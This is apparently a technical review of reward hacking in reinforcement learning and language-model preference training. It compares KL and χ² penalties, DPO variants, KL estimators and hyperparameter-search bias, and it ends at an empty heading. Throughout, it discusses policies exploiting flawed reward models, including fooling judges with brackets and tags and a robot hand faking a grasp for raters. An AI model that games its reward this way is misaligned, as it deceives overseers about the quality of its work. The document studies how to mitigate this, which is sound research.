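Searching over coefficients helps only if a suitable one exists. One way to check is to compare three policies: the reference policy, a good one and a hacking one. The good policy must have the highest penalized score. Let G and H be the proxy gains of the good and hacking policies over the reference policy, and D_G and D_H their divergences from it. If the hacking policy has both the higher proxy reward and the larger divergence, the coefficient has to satisfy

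(H − G)/(D_H − D_G) < λ < G/D_G.

The hacking policy scores highest if the coefficient is below this range, and the reference policy does if it is above. If the hacking policy has a higher proxy reward than the good policy and is no farther from the reference policy, no coefficient makes the good policy score highest.

For example, suppose the good policy spends all its time in situations that take up 1% of the reference policy's time, and gains 1 in proxy reward. The hacking policy spends all its time in a different set of situations and gains 2. Within its set, each policy keeps the same relative frequencies as the reference policy. The table lists the coefficients that work.

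| Hacking situations' share of the reference policy's time | KL | √χ² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | none | none |
| 0.4% | none | none | 0.0067 to 0.0101 |
| 0.1% | none | 0.046 to 0.101 | 0.0011 to 0.0101 |
| 0.001% | 0.145 to 0.217 | 0.0033 to 0.101 | 0.00001 to 0.0101 |

With χ², a coefficient can work only if the hacking situations are about twice as rare as the good ones. They must be about four times as rare with √χ² and 100 times as rare with KL. χ² therefore helps when the hack is moderately rarer than the good behavior, but changing the divergence can't help when the hack is more common.

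Passing this check doesn't guarantee success, because a fourth policy may have the highest penalized reward. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and a rare exploit, the policy that always gives the good answer passes under reverse KL for β between 0.22 and 0.39. But at β = 0.3, the optimal policy gives the exploit 18% of the time, and its gold reward is −0.26.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) filters the training experience instead of using a distance penalty, because a distance penalty can block good changes along with bad ones. Before learning from a surprising experience, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It scores both with its current estimate of future reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

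In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the gold reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack. But the method needs initial data free of hacking. In the gridworlds, random exploration soon finds the exploit, so Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in versions without it. Developers can build such versions only if they know what the exploit is.

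### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the definition based on correlation but optimize for the worst case directly. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy with the highest return under the least favorable one. With rewards in standard deviations, and x for the policy's proxy gain, they maximize

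r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − x²).

After subtracting x², the penalty no longer counts the part of the drift that the proxy gain accounts for, so the guarantee is tighter. In the example with r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the guaranteed gold gain rises from 0.375 to 0.46.

A tighter guarantee doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of policy. For positive x, the formula increases with proxy gain and decreases with χ², so with exact optimization the best policy has the highest proxy reward available at its χ². An ordinary χ² penalty with the right coefficient would find the same policy. The new objective can still help a developer choose that coefficient.

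Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original χ² method, and their gold rewards were competitive. They computed each worst case at the value of r they had used for training, which favors their method. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also tested policies on 1,000 random reward functions at each of several correlations. Their policies had higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

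Part of the improvement came from better estimates of the occupancy ratios. They found that the original program gave the discriminator too few updates, so its policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator longer also improved the original χ² method's worst-case returns. The earlier comparison between χ² and KL therefore depends on how well an undertrained network estimated the ratios. Their baselines don't include a KL penalty, so it remains unclear how KL would do with a better discriminator.

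### A planner with exponential or linear weights

Planning at the time of use removes the noise of policy training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied a robot controller that draws 256 variations on a plan from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations or logged data. The controller scores each variation with a reward model learned from preferences, takes a weighted average of the plans, executes the first action and plans again. Weights that grow exponentially with the score correspond to a KL penalty, and weights that rise linearly above a cutoff correspond to a χ² penalty.

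Bakshi and Bose varied the penalty strength, which they call temperature, on two simulated walking robots and three robot-arm tasks. They plotted true return, the gold reward here, against the square root of the KL between the weights and a uniform average. Within each task, the results for the exponential and χ² rules fell near a single curve. A curve fitted only to the exponential results predicted the χ² results to within 16% to 57% of their spread. Bakshi and Bose conclude that χ² weights "help mainly by moving less".

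This is the most direct support so far for extending the stopping-point claim to χ², but the match is loose in some tasks and the distance measure favors KL. Sampling also tends to miss the rarest exploits, where χ² should have its largest advantage. With 256 plans, most samples miss an exploit that appears in one plan in a thousand, and no weight can exceed 256 times the average.

The table shows returns at a very weak penalty for a cheetah-like robot, a hopping robot, and an arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. The last row shows returns for a χ² rule with a calibrated penalty strength.

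| True return | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planning | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| χ² weights, calibrated | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

At the same weak penalty, χ² clearly leads only on the cheetah task. As the penalty approaches zero, both rules converge on picking the top-scoring plan.

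Calibration matters much more on the other tasks. Bakshi and Bose prove that when only the spread of the reward model's errors across a planner's plans is known, χ² weights give the best worst-case guarantee, provided that λ√χ² equals this spread. They estimate the spread from 100 pairs of plans ranked by true return, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. The calibrated rule also averages five reward models, and their main comparison doesn't include an exponential rule with the same calibration. The improvement in the last row is therefore evidence for choosing the penalty strength well, and can't be credited to χ² alone.

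Their tests also show why the correlation r is hard to estimate from labeled data. One drawer reward model agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. Collecting half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's behavior raised the exponential rule's return from 504 to 834 without a change of divergence.

### From control tasks to text

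The largest gain in the control tasks disappears when a language model answers a single prompt. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the response does not affect later prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the action and occupancy versions of any f-divergence are equal in this setting. If each token counts as a separate action, the two KL divergences are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given partial text.

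The only remaining difference is the choice of divergence. The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model providing the gold reward. Both penalties were tested at the same nine coefficients, with five seeds at each.

χ² reached a median gold reward of 16.94 ± 0.07 at its best coefficient, compared with 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL and 16.37 for the starting model. χ² beat the starting model at five coefficients, over a hundredfold range, and KL did so at only two. This is good evidence for tolerance, but the gap between the peaks is small next to the variation between KL runs.

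GPT-4o mini also compared each model's answers with the starting model's. The median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL, but one KL run won only 11.9%. The KL runs had similar gold rewards, so the large reward model's scores seem not to have reflected most of that failure. KL's best coefficient was again close to a collapse, since the next lower coefficient gave a median gold reward of 12.73. The two KL coefficients that beat the starting model differed by about a factor of three, and a value between them might have been safer.

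The KL baseline may not have been reverse KL. For each sampled response, Laidlaw and colleagues add λ(log u + 1/u − 1) to the training loss, where u is the ratio of trained to reference probability. This term averages to the reverse KL penalty, but training follows its gradient. Over responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient of log u averages to zero, and the gradient of 1/u averages to the gradient of forward KL. The gradient of their χ² term, λ(u + 1/u − 2), averages to λ times the gradient of forward KL plus half the χ² divergence. If the program differentiates these terms as written, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of χ² and forward KL. This calculation is only approximate because PPO reuses each batch for several updates. Still, forward KL restrains large ratios less than reverse KL does, which would make the baseline weaker than the usual one.

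The control tasks differ from text in other ways that affect χ². Their designers chose proxies with known flaws, whereas a reward model for text can have many small errors that nobody has identified. Different policies in a simulator also pass through similar states, so a discriminator can learn how often each policy visits them. Long text responses rarely repeat, so χ² is much harder to estimate for them.

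Occupancy could matter again for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, as Laidlaw and colleagues expect. For example, two different sequences of commands might leave a database in the same state. Under an action penalty, unfamiliar commands would count against the model even if the result were ordinary, while under a penalty on the database's final state they would not. Their language-model experiment used single responses, so it doesn't test this.

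## How hyperparameter search changes the comparison

The simulated tasks required little enough compute to allow five runs at each of a dozen penalty coefficients. Comparisons on language models usually use one to three runs at a handful of settings, so how the divergences rank can depend as much on the hyperparameter search as on the divergences themselves. In some programs, the penalty labeled KL also isn't reverse KL.

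### Other settings that limit drift

In DPO, β determines how far apart the log ratios of two responses must move before the loss levels off. The learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the log ratios can move. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales gradients so that each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. One epoch of their summarization data takes about 573 updates. Their best learning rate for DPO starts at 0.0000007 and decays to zero, so no weight can move by much more than 0.0002 in one epoch. Doubling the learning rate or the number of epochs doubles this limit.

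The rescaling also means that β has almost no effect early in training, because the gradient of the DPO loss starts out proportional to β and Adam cancels that factor. β begins to matter when β times the difference in log ratios gets close to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, the best β for DPO was 0.003, so the difference would have to reach about 333 nats. If it never got that large, the learning rate and the single epoch kept the policy near the reference, and the implicit KL penalty had very little effect.

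A β that is too large causes a different failure. If the reference policy favors the rejected response by more than Δr/β nats, where Δr is the difference in reward, the exact KL solution still gives that response the higher probability (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*). For Δr = 1, the threshold is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Yang and colleagues treat this as a gap in the derivation of DPO, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning with the same penalty produces the same ranking, and a smaller β would correct it in both cases.

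PPO also limits the policy through clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor, often 1.2, on any one batch of responses. Twenty batches at the full rate would still multiply the probability by 38, so clipping only slows the policy down, and how far the policy moves depends on when training stops.

In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) give an example of how much hyperparameter choices matter. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and LoRA, changing only 0.2% of the weights, and compared it with a public model that had trained all its weights on the same data. The public model had stopped at the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while their runs kept improving until about step 100. Leaving LoRA's scaling factor at its default of 1, instead of setting it to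 64, lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

A bad value for any of these settings can make a KL baseline drift too far or hardly improve. An experimenter who varies only the divergence may then blame KL.

### Best of four against best of one

Suppose an experimenter runs k trials of a method and reports the highest score. If F(x) is the chance that one trial scores below x, the best of k independent trials scores below x with probability F(x)^k, so its expected score is

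E[best of k] = ∫ x · k F(x)^(k−1) F′(x) dx.

For normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m + c_k·s.

| Trials, k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_k | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 2.51 |

Suppose two equally good methods each have a mean win rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between trials. If one method gets four trials, the other gets one, and only the best trial of each is reported, the reported win rates will average 52.1% and 50%. The method with four trials will also score higher in 80% of such comparisons, because each of the five trials is equally likely to be the highest and four of them belong to that method.

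Retesting the winner on new seeds and prompts removes this error only if the trials differed by chance alone. Suppose the settings differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of four trials then appears 3.7 points better than an average trial, and about 2.6 of those points are real. A retest removes the other 1.1, but the comparison remains unfair because the second method might also have gained 2.6 points from a search.

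The χPO experiment had this kind of imbalance, because only χPO had extra parameters to tune. If the four combinations that Huang and colleagues tried at each β had been equally good, picking the highest of four three-seed averages would have added about 1.3 points to χPO's score at the standard setting. Its lead there was 0.7. (This assumes that they chose by the same scores they reported.)

The table also shows that a difference in search size matters most when one search is very small. On Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 44 settings for a method called ORPO and 24 for DPO, but the extra 20 trials raise the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

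An expected-best curve shows the effect of search directly. From n trials with scores x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, average the best score over every possible subset of k trials:

E_k = Σᵢ xᵢ · C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take the invented scores from the start, with reverse KL at 40, 55 and 30 and a rival at 53, 55 and 52. With one randomly chosen β, the rival leads by 11.7 points. With two it leads by 4.3, and with all three the lead is zero. Curves that start apart and meet like this are what the tolerance claim predicts, whereas under the higher-curve claim they should stay apart. Applied to the six settings in the χPO experiment, the same calculation gives χPO a lead of 25.5 points with one trial, 12.8 with two, 6.2 with three and 0.7 with all six.

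### How many seeds a small gap needs

That last gap of 0.7 points is too small for three seeds to settle. The standard errors at that setting were 1.3 points for χPO and 2.1 for DPO. Multiplying by √3 gives standard deviations between seeds of 2.25 and 3.64. To detect a true difference d with 80% power, using the usual 5% two-sided test, each method needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (2.25² + 3.64²) / d²

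seeds. The numerator is about 144.

| True difference (points) | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds per method | 293 | 144 | 36 | 6 |

With three seeds per method, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 7 points or more.

These numbers are rough because a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be off by a factor of two, which changes the required number of seeds by a factor of four. Pairing runs reduces the number needed when both methods share a seed's data order and starting point. If their scores then had a correlation of 0.5, about 162 pairs would be enough.

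More seeds don't make up for too few prompts. All the runs used the same 512 posts as prompts, and with a different set the other method might come out ahead by a point or two. If each win or loss were an independent coin flip, detecting a 0.7-point difference would take about 79,000 judged prompts per method. Judging both methods on the same prompts lowers that number, but is very unlikely to bring it down to 512.

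Few developers would pay for hundreds of training runs to find a gain of 0.7 points. An experiment with 36 seeds per method would be more useful, since it could probably show whether the gap is as large as 2 points.

### KL penalties that do not penalize reverse KL

DPO applies the KL penalty through an exact formula. Reinforcement learning programs have to estimate it from sampled responses, and how they estimate it can change which divergence they penalize. With u = π/π_ref as before, the common estimates are K1 = log u, K2 = ½(log u)² and K3 = log u + 1/u − 1. K1 and K3 both average to the reverse KL divergence, and K3 is often less noisy.

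The KL estimate can be subtracted from the reward, or its formula can be added to the training loss and differentiated. Differentiating the formula accounts for how its value changes on a fixed set of samples, but not for how the policy changes which samples appear, so an estimate that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient.

The penalty that training applies depends on whether k(u) is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Because π∇log π = π_ref∇u, subtracting k(u) from the reward has the same average effect as a penalty with f′(u) = k(u). Adding k(u) to the loss corresponds to f′(u) = u·k′(u). Adding a constant to f′ makes no difference.

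| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reverse KL | No penalty on average |
| K2 | A nonconvex penalty | Reverse KL |
| K3 | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Forward KL |

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) derived the results for the loss and checked them on small problems with exact answers. When they tried to reduce KL with K1 in the loss, KL rose because the gradient was pure noise. K3 reduced KL more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the K3 policy approached the forward KL solution, β/(λ − r), instead of the exponential one.

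K3's effect in the loss comes entirely from the term 1/u − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the strength of the regularization without changing the average of the estimate.

Putting K3 in the reward is worse. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two tokens and the trained policy gives one of them 99% of the time. Reverse KL is 0.637 nats and forward KL is 1.614, so the penalty, which is reverse KL minus forward KL, is −0.977. A negative penalty is a bonus for lowering the other token's probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

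Long responses add a complication because programs usually compute these estimates one token at a time, and a token-level loss leaves out each token's effect on later ones. Suppose an odd first word leads into text where the two models disagree at every step. The correct gradient includes that later disagreement in the first word's penalty, but a token-level loss doesn't. So K2 in the loss gives only part of the reverse KL gradient for a whole response. K3 gives the summed gradients of the forward KLs over next tokens, and Tang and Munos show that this sum isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

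Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the K1 and K3 estimators of KL, placing each in either the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems with automatically checked final answers, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

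K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable option. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6.2% higher in relative terms on math tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's relative gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. GRPO made K3 in the loss popular, so many programs described as using a reverse KL penalty use the weaker option by default.

Equal β doesn't mean equal drift, so this comparison has the same flaw that it helps reveal in others. Performance improved for both options as β fell, and 0.05 was the lowest positive value tested, so a smaller β might narrow the gap. Because the rewards checked answers accurately, the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization. It does show that two programs with the same reported setting, "KL, β = 0.05", can produce clearly different models.

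The choice also matters in asynchronous training, where the responses come from slightly outdated copies of the policy. None of the four options has the correct gradient in this setting, but Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each kept training stable at β = 0.005. Training became unstable with the other two options and with no penalty.

Several papers offer corrections. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies K3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but whose derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses K3 for the reported value and K2 for the gradient. It also notes that K2's gradient becomes biased on outdated responses, though generally less than the gradients of K1 and K3. In tests on diffusion language models, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that K2 stayed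 smooth, while K1 in the loss sent the KL estimate far below zero, even though a true KL is never negative.

K3 in the loss is the most worrying case for a comparison with χ², and the language-model baseline of Laidlaw and colleagues contains the same formula. In the three-response example, forward KL at its best β reached only about half the gold reward of reverse KL. Another divergence could therefore beat a thoroughly tuned K3 baseline without being better than reverse KL.

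### Five penalties at one β

Sun and colleagues compared five penalties, each subtracted from the reward at β = 0.02. They trained three models with each penalty and measured win rates against an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

| Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| KL (K1) | 46.7 |
| K2 | 47.1 |
| KL, with negative values set to zero | 47.5 |
| None | 48.2 |
| K3 | 49.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 49.8 |

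Jensen-Shannon leads KL by 3.1 points, and Sun and colleagues conclude that other regularizers can improve performance. Training without a penalty, which is the same as setting β = 0 in the KL penalty, scored 48.2%. A sweep that included β = 0 would therefore have given KL at least that score, apart from noise, and cut the lead to 1.6 points or less. As Sun and colleagues suggest, LoRA was probably already limiting drift, so the KL penalty at this strength mostly limited the policy's improvement.

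K1 and K3 estimate the same quantity, but their win rates differ by 2.3 points. The calculation above may explain why. When the policy changes little, reverse and forward KL are almost equal, so K3 in the reward barely penalizes the policy, and its score is close to the score without a penalty. These runs may have avoided the collapse that Shah and colleagues saw because they used a small β, LoRA and short training.

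The Jensen-Shannon penalty also differs somewhat from the divergence it is named after. Sun and colleagues' formula sets negative terms to zero, so it subtracts reward from any token whose probability has changed, whether up or down. If a token has become less likely, this pushes its probability down further. The penalty is at most 0.35 per token before it is multiplied by β. The best score in the table may therefore come from a weak penalty that isn't an f-divergence, and it provides little evidence about the choice of f.

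### What retuning did to the gaps

Gorbatovski and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to remove such problems, using about 651 GPU-days. They gave DPO and seven competitors the same starting models and data and tuned each method separately. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, the tuned win rates ranged from 87.2% for ASFT to 92.6%, and DPO had 91.2%. The seven methods other than ASFT were within 2.4 points of each other. Each win rate comes from 500 summaries and has a standard error of a little over a point, so the ranking of the top seven could easily change on new posts.

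ASFT also shows how much skipping the search can lower a method's win rate. Its original version has no β, which is equivalent to fixing β at 1. Tuning β raised its win rate on this task by 43.4 points, compared with 7.0 points for ORPO, another method without a β. A comparison of the original ASFT with a tuned DPO would have shown a gap of more than 40 points, nearly all of it due to this one setting.

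The methods still differed after tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, DPO and the three other methods that compare the two responses in a pair scored 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Four methods that raise or lower each response's probability separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a method compares responses or treats them separately matters most, and that the formula for the implicit reward, where the divergence enters, is secondary.

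Their own results for forward KL don't fit that conclusion well. They tested forward KL in the DPO loss on math problems, after a separate sweep over six values of β.

| Average score on six math benchmarks (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (reverse KL) | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO, SimPO and ORPO | 28.9 to 30.0 | 31.5 to 32.8 |
| Four methods that treat responses separately | 28.4 to 29.4 | 30.8 to 31.0 |
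| DPO loss with forward KL | 26.7 | 28.4 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowers the score by 3.4 points on the 7B model and 4.4 on the 14B model, a larger drop than from switching to any of the methods that treat responses separately. Forward KL was tuned over fewer learning rates, with two on the 7B model and one on the 14B model, compared with four for DPO. But its best β was inside the tested range, so testing a wider range of β probably wouldn't close the gap.

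A likely reason is that, as described earlier, raising the preferred response's probability can add a limited amount to its implicit reward. At forward KL's best β of 0.005, that limit is only 0.005.

So the choice of divergence can matter after tuning, at least when the alternative restrains large ratios less than reverse KL does. The study also shows that careful tuning removes many reported advantages. This is a reason to expect the same of a χ² advantage measured at only one or two values of β, though the study didn't test χ² or χPO.

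### When a forgiving β is worth having

Searching over β only helps if the developer can recognize the best result. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO at several values of β and scored the models on MT-Bench. Only β = 0.01 did reasonably well, and some of the other values left the model worse than before preference training. The training curves and the results on held-out preference data looked similar across all the values, so a developer who watched only those would have had little warning of the poor scores.

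Developers also can't simply copy β from an earlier project. In the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO's best β ranged from 0.003 to 0.1 across six combinations of model and task. On the same instruction data, it was 0.01 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for an 8-billion-parameter one. IPO's best β was 0.001 for both Llama models and for Mistral 7B.

A penalty that works over a wide range of β is valuable under these conditions. In the invented example above, the rival's average lead of 11.7 points is a real advantage for a developer who cannot tell which of the three values is best, who can afford only one large run, or whose judge misses the kind of failure that a small β causes.

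Developers can get part of this benefit without a new divergence. They can't see gold reward, but they can measure KL during training and adjust β to keep KL near a target. This protects against the sudden collapse that a very small β can cause. They still have to choose the target, and the right one varies with the reward model and the task.

A shared grid of β values can be an unfair test of tolerance, because β = 0.005 is a far weaker penalty in DPO than in χPO, and the grid can place one method near its best value and the other far from it. A more informative test would find each method's best β and report how much gold reward the method loses at a third of that value and at three times that value. The range must also be limited to values a developer might try. Adding a run at β = 0.0005 to the χPO experiment would probably have widened the average gap, but no developer who had seen DPO's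 results at 0.005 would have gone lower.

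## Whether small synthetic results carry over to frontier training

In the studies and technical reports discussed here, the largest model used to compare divergences has 14 billion parameters, and that experiment tested forward KL. The largest model trained with χPO has 8 billion. To judge whether χ² would help a frontier developer, we therefore have to extrapolate from short runs against a fixed reward model to long runs with mixed rewards and tools. Some of these differences should widen the gap between reverse KL and χ², and others should shrink it.

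### Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy

Gao and colleagues built their gold model and all their proxies on the GPT-3 architecture. They list correlation between reward models as one reason the synthetic setting might not match real training. For example, if the gold model and a proxy both overrate a confident tone, a policy that learns to exploit this error raises the measured gold reward and so appears to improve.

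When the gold model shares the proxy's error on a rare, high-scoring response, a comparison at equal KL is biased in favor of reverse KL. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and a rare exploit, suppose the gold model scores the exploit at 2, as the proxy does, instead of −5. At 2.3 nats, the measured gold reward would be 1.13 for reverse KL and 1.02 for χ², while the true values are −0.70 and 0.88. The more the gold model resembles the proxy, the closer the experiment is to a comparison of proxy rewards, where reverse KL has a built-in advantage at equal KL.

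Errors spread evenly over all responses distort the comparison less. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy adds two independent normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, one of which the gold model shares. Two-thirds of any gain in proxy reward is then a real gain in quality, but the gold score rises by five-sixths of the proxy gain. Since selection depends only on the proxy score under both penalties, the gold model overstates the real gain by a quarter for each and still ranks the penalties correctly.

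A gold model also makes errors. In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, two artificial judges disagreed about whether one of the KL runs had failed. None of the language-model comparisons of χ² with reverse KL described above had people judge the final responses, so we don't know whether people would see the same gaps.

A policy can also learn to fool human raters. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiment leaves out all errors of this kind because it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. A χ² penalty would restrain such behavior more than reverse KL does if the reference policy rarely produces it, but neither penalty would prevent a common habit such as flattery.

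The labels in the synthetic design are also cleaner than human ones. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels at random but got noisier results. If raters pick the wrong response at random a quarter of the time, the average signal in each label falls by half, and learning small differences in reward takes about four times as many pairs. Unless the developer has collected enough extra data, the reward estimates will have more errors whose effects the penalty must limit, so the choice of divergence should matter more.

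For DPO, by contrast, a synthetic experiment with noise-free labels may exaggerate the tendency to keep pushing the log ratios apart. If one response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the log ratios separate, so training has no natural stopping point. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a clearly better response wins only 75% of the time, and over many similar pairs the loss is lowest at an implicit reward lead of 1.1. The experiments that compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries used human labels, so noise-free labels don't explain their results.

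### Larger policies and larger reward models

The evidence on policy size looks contradictory. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected overoptimization, whether the reward model had 12 million or 3 billion parameters. But Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest model overoptimized soonest in their DPO experiments.

One likely explanation is that a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy brings a larger implicit reward model. Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy while holding the reward model fixed, and they also found that larger reward models reduced overoptimization. On this reading, the two studies agree that the size of the reward model matters and that the size of the policy alone matters little.

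Frontier developers can train large reward models as well as large policies. If their reward models make fewer and smaller errors, any penalty has less to correct, and the difference in results between two well-tuned penalties should shrink.

However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and they call for tests of more sizes. The model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI describes in *GLM-4.5* (2025) has 355 billion parameters, about 59 times as many as their larger policy, though the comparison is rough because GLM-4.5 uses only part of its network for each token. Two sizes are also too few to show whether an effect levels off or accelerates as policies grow.

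Gao and colleagues also warn that their fitted curves may not hold once a model can deliberately manipulate its reward, an ability they thought the models they tested lacked. A more capable policy might find exploits that a small one never would. If the reference policy rarely produces those exploits, a steep penalty on large ratios could help more than it did in the small experiments. Greater capability could therefore widen the gap between divergences, even as better reward models narrow it.

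Pooling results from several model sizes can also mislead. With IPO, Rafailov and colleagues found a weak positive relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked preference pairs and how often its responses won. The relation appeared only because larger models did better on both, and it disappeared within any one size. Ranking accuracy therefore wouldn't help a developer choose a good penalty for a large model.

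### Fresh labels during training

Most of the experiments above optimize against a single reward model throughout. Gao and colleagues considered a procedure in which developers instead retrain the reward model on fresh labels in each round. If √KL adds up across rounds, as they assumed, a total drift of 10 nats spread evenly over five rounds is only 0.4 nats per round.

The choice of divergence matters less when steps are smaller. In the three-response example, χ² leads reverse KL by 1.58 in gold reward at 2.3 nats but by only 0.16 at 0.47 nats. If people then compare 10,000 new pairs of responses from each policy at 0.47 nats, the exploit appears about 640 times in the reverse KL policy's responses and about 180 times in the χ² policy's. Either number is probably enough to train the next reward model to score the exploit lower, as long as the raters recognize it.

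Refreshing the reward model should therefore shrink the advantage of χ², but it wouldn't remove every error. In Gao and colleagues' formula, fresh labels make the gold reward curve bend downward less, but independent noise in the reward still lowers its initial slope. Of the divergence comparisons above, only Wu and colleagues' small simulation kept adding labels, and it didn't compare gold rewards.

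### Programmed checks and model judges

In current training runs, many rewards come from a program that checks the answer or a language model that judges it. Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026) describes pass-or-fail rewards for math, science, code and problems that require tools, with judge models or automatic evaluation systems chosen for each domain. On a single prompt with a two-valued reward, every smooth, strictly convex f gives the same set of policies, so pass-or-fail rewards tend to reduce the difference between penalties.

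Random errors in the check don't change that conclusion if they depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The average rewards are then 0.9 and 0.3, which are still only two values. The noise has the same effect as a larger β. At β = 0.1, reverse KL multiplies the odds of a right answer by e⁶, or about 400, compared with e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for a perfect check.

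*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes how a KL penalty changes training on noisy checks of this kind. A penalty on the total probability of wrong answers pulls their log odds back towards the reference value, at a speed proportional to β and to their distance from it. This penalty does not affect which wrong answers the policy gives. The full reverse KL penalty also restrains shifts in probability among the correct answers and among the wrong ones, so it can help preserve different ways of solving a problem even when the reward treats them alike.

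A pass-or-fail judge can still create more than two reward levels if some wrong answers pass more often than others. Suppose a reference policy gives right answers 30% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 69.9% of the time and a trick answer 0.1% of the time. The judge passes right answers 90% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 5% of the time and the trick answer 99% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy is right, with χ² defined to include the factor of ½.

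| Penalty | Best β | Right answers at the best β | Right answers at a tenth of that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.107 | 99.2% | 6% |
| χ² | 0.256 | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The two penalties reach nearly the same peak because the judge's score gap between right answers and ordinary wrong ones is much larger than its gap between right answers and the trick. A moderate β therefore removes the ordinary mistakes without making the trick common. But when β is ten times too small, performance collapses with reverse KL and barely changes with χ². Experiments using a judge with this kind of flaw would give strong evidence that χ² is more tolerant of a badly chosen β, but almost none that it reaches a higher peak.

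How developers combine rewards matters too. Ackermann and colleagues describe rule-based rewards that often add a correctness score to a format score. A wrong answer then earns more in the right format than in the wrong one, which gives a policy something to learn besides correctness. The small project behind *Aryabhata 2* (2026) multiplies the two scores instead. If each is 0 or 1, only a correct answer in the right format earns anything, and the reward is two-valued again.

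Small judges may make model-based rewards look easier to exploit than they are at the frontier. In an experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a policy learned to use brackets and tags to fool a judge that had 1.5 billion parameters and was given the correct answer. A stronger judge would probably resist that trick, but frontier policies are also stronger and might find subtler ones.

Zhipu AI reports in *GLM-5* that reward models that output a single score are easier to exploit than those that write out an evaluation, though the latter give noisier scores. For general conversation, Zhipu AI combines both kinds with rule-based checks. An exploit then has to get past several kinds of scorer, so the surviving errors may look quite different from those of the single small proxy in a synthetic experiment.

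### Long responses, rare exploits and tools

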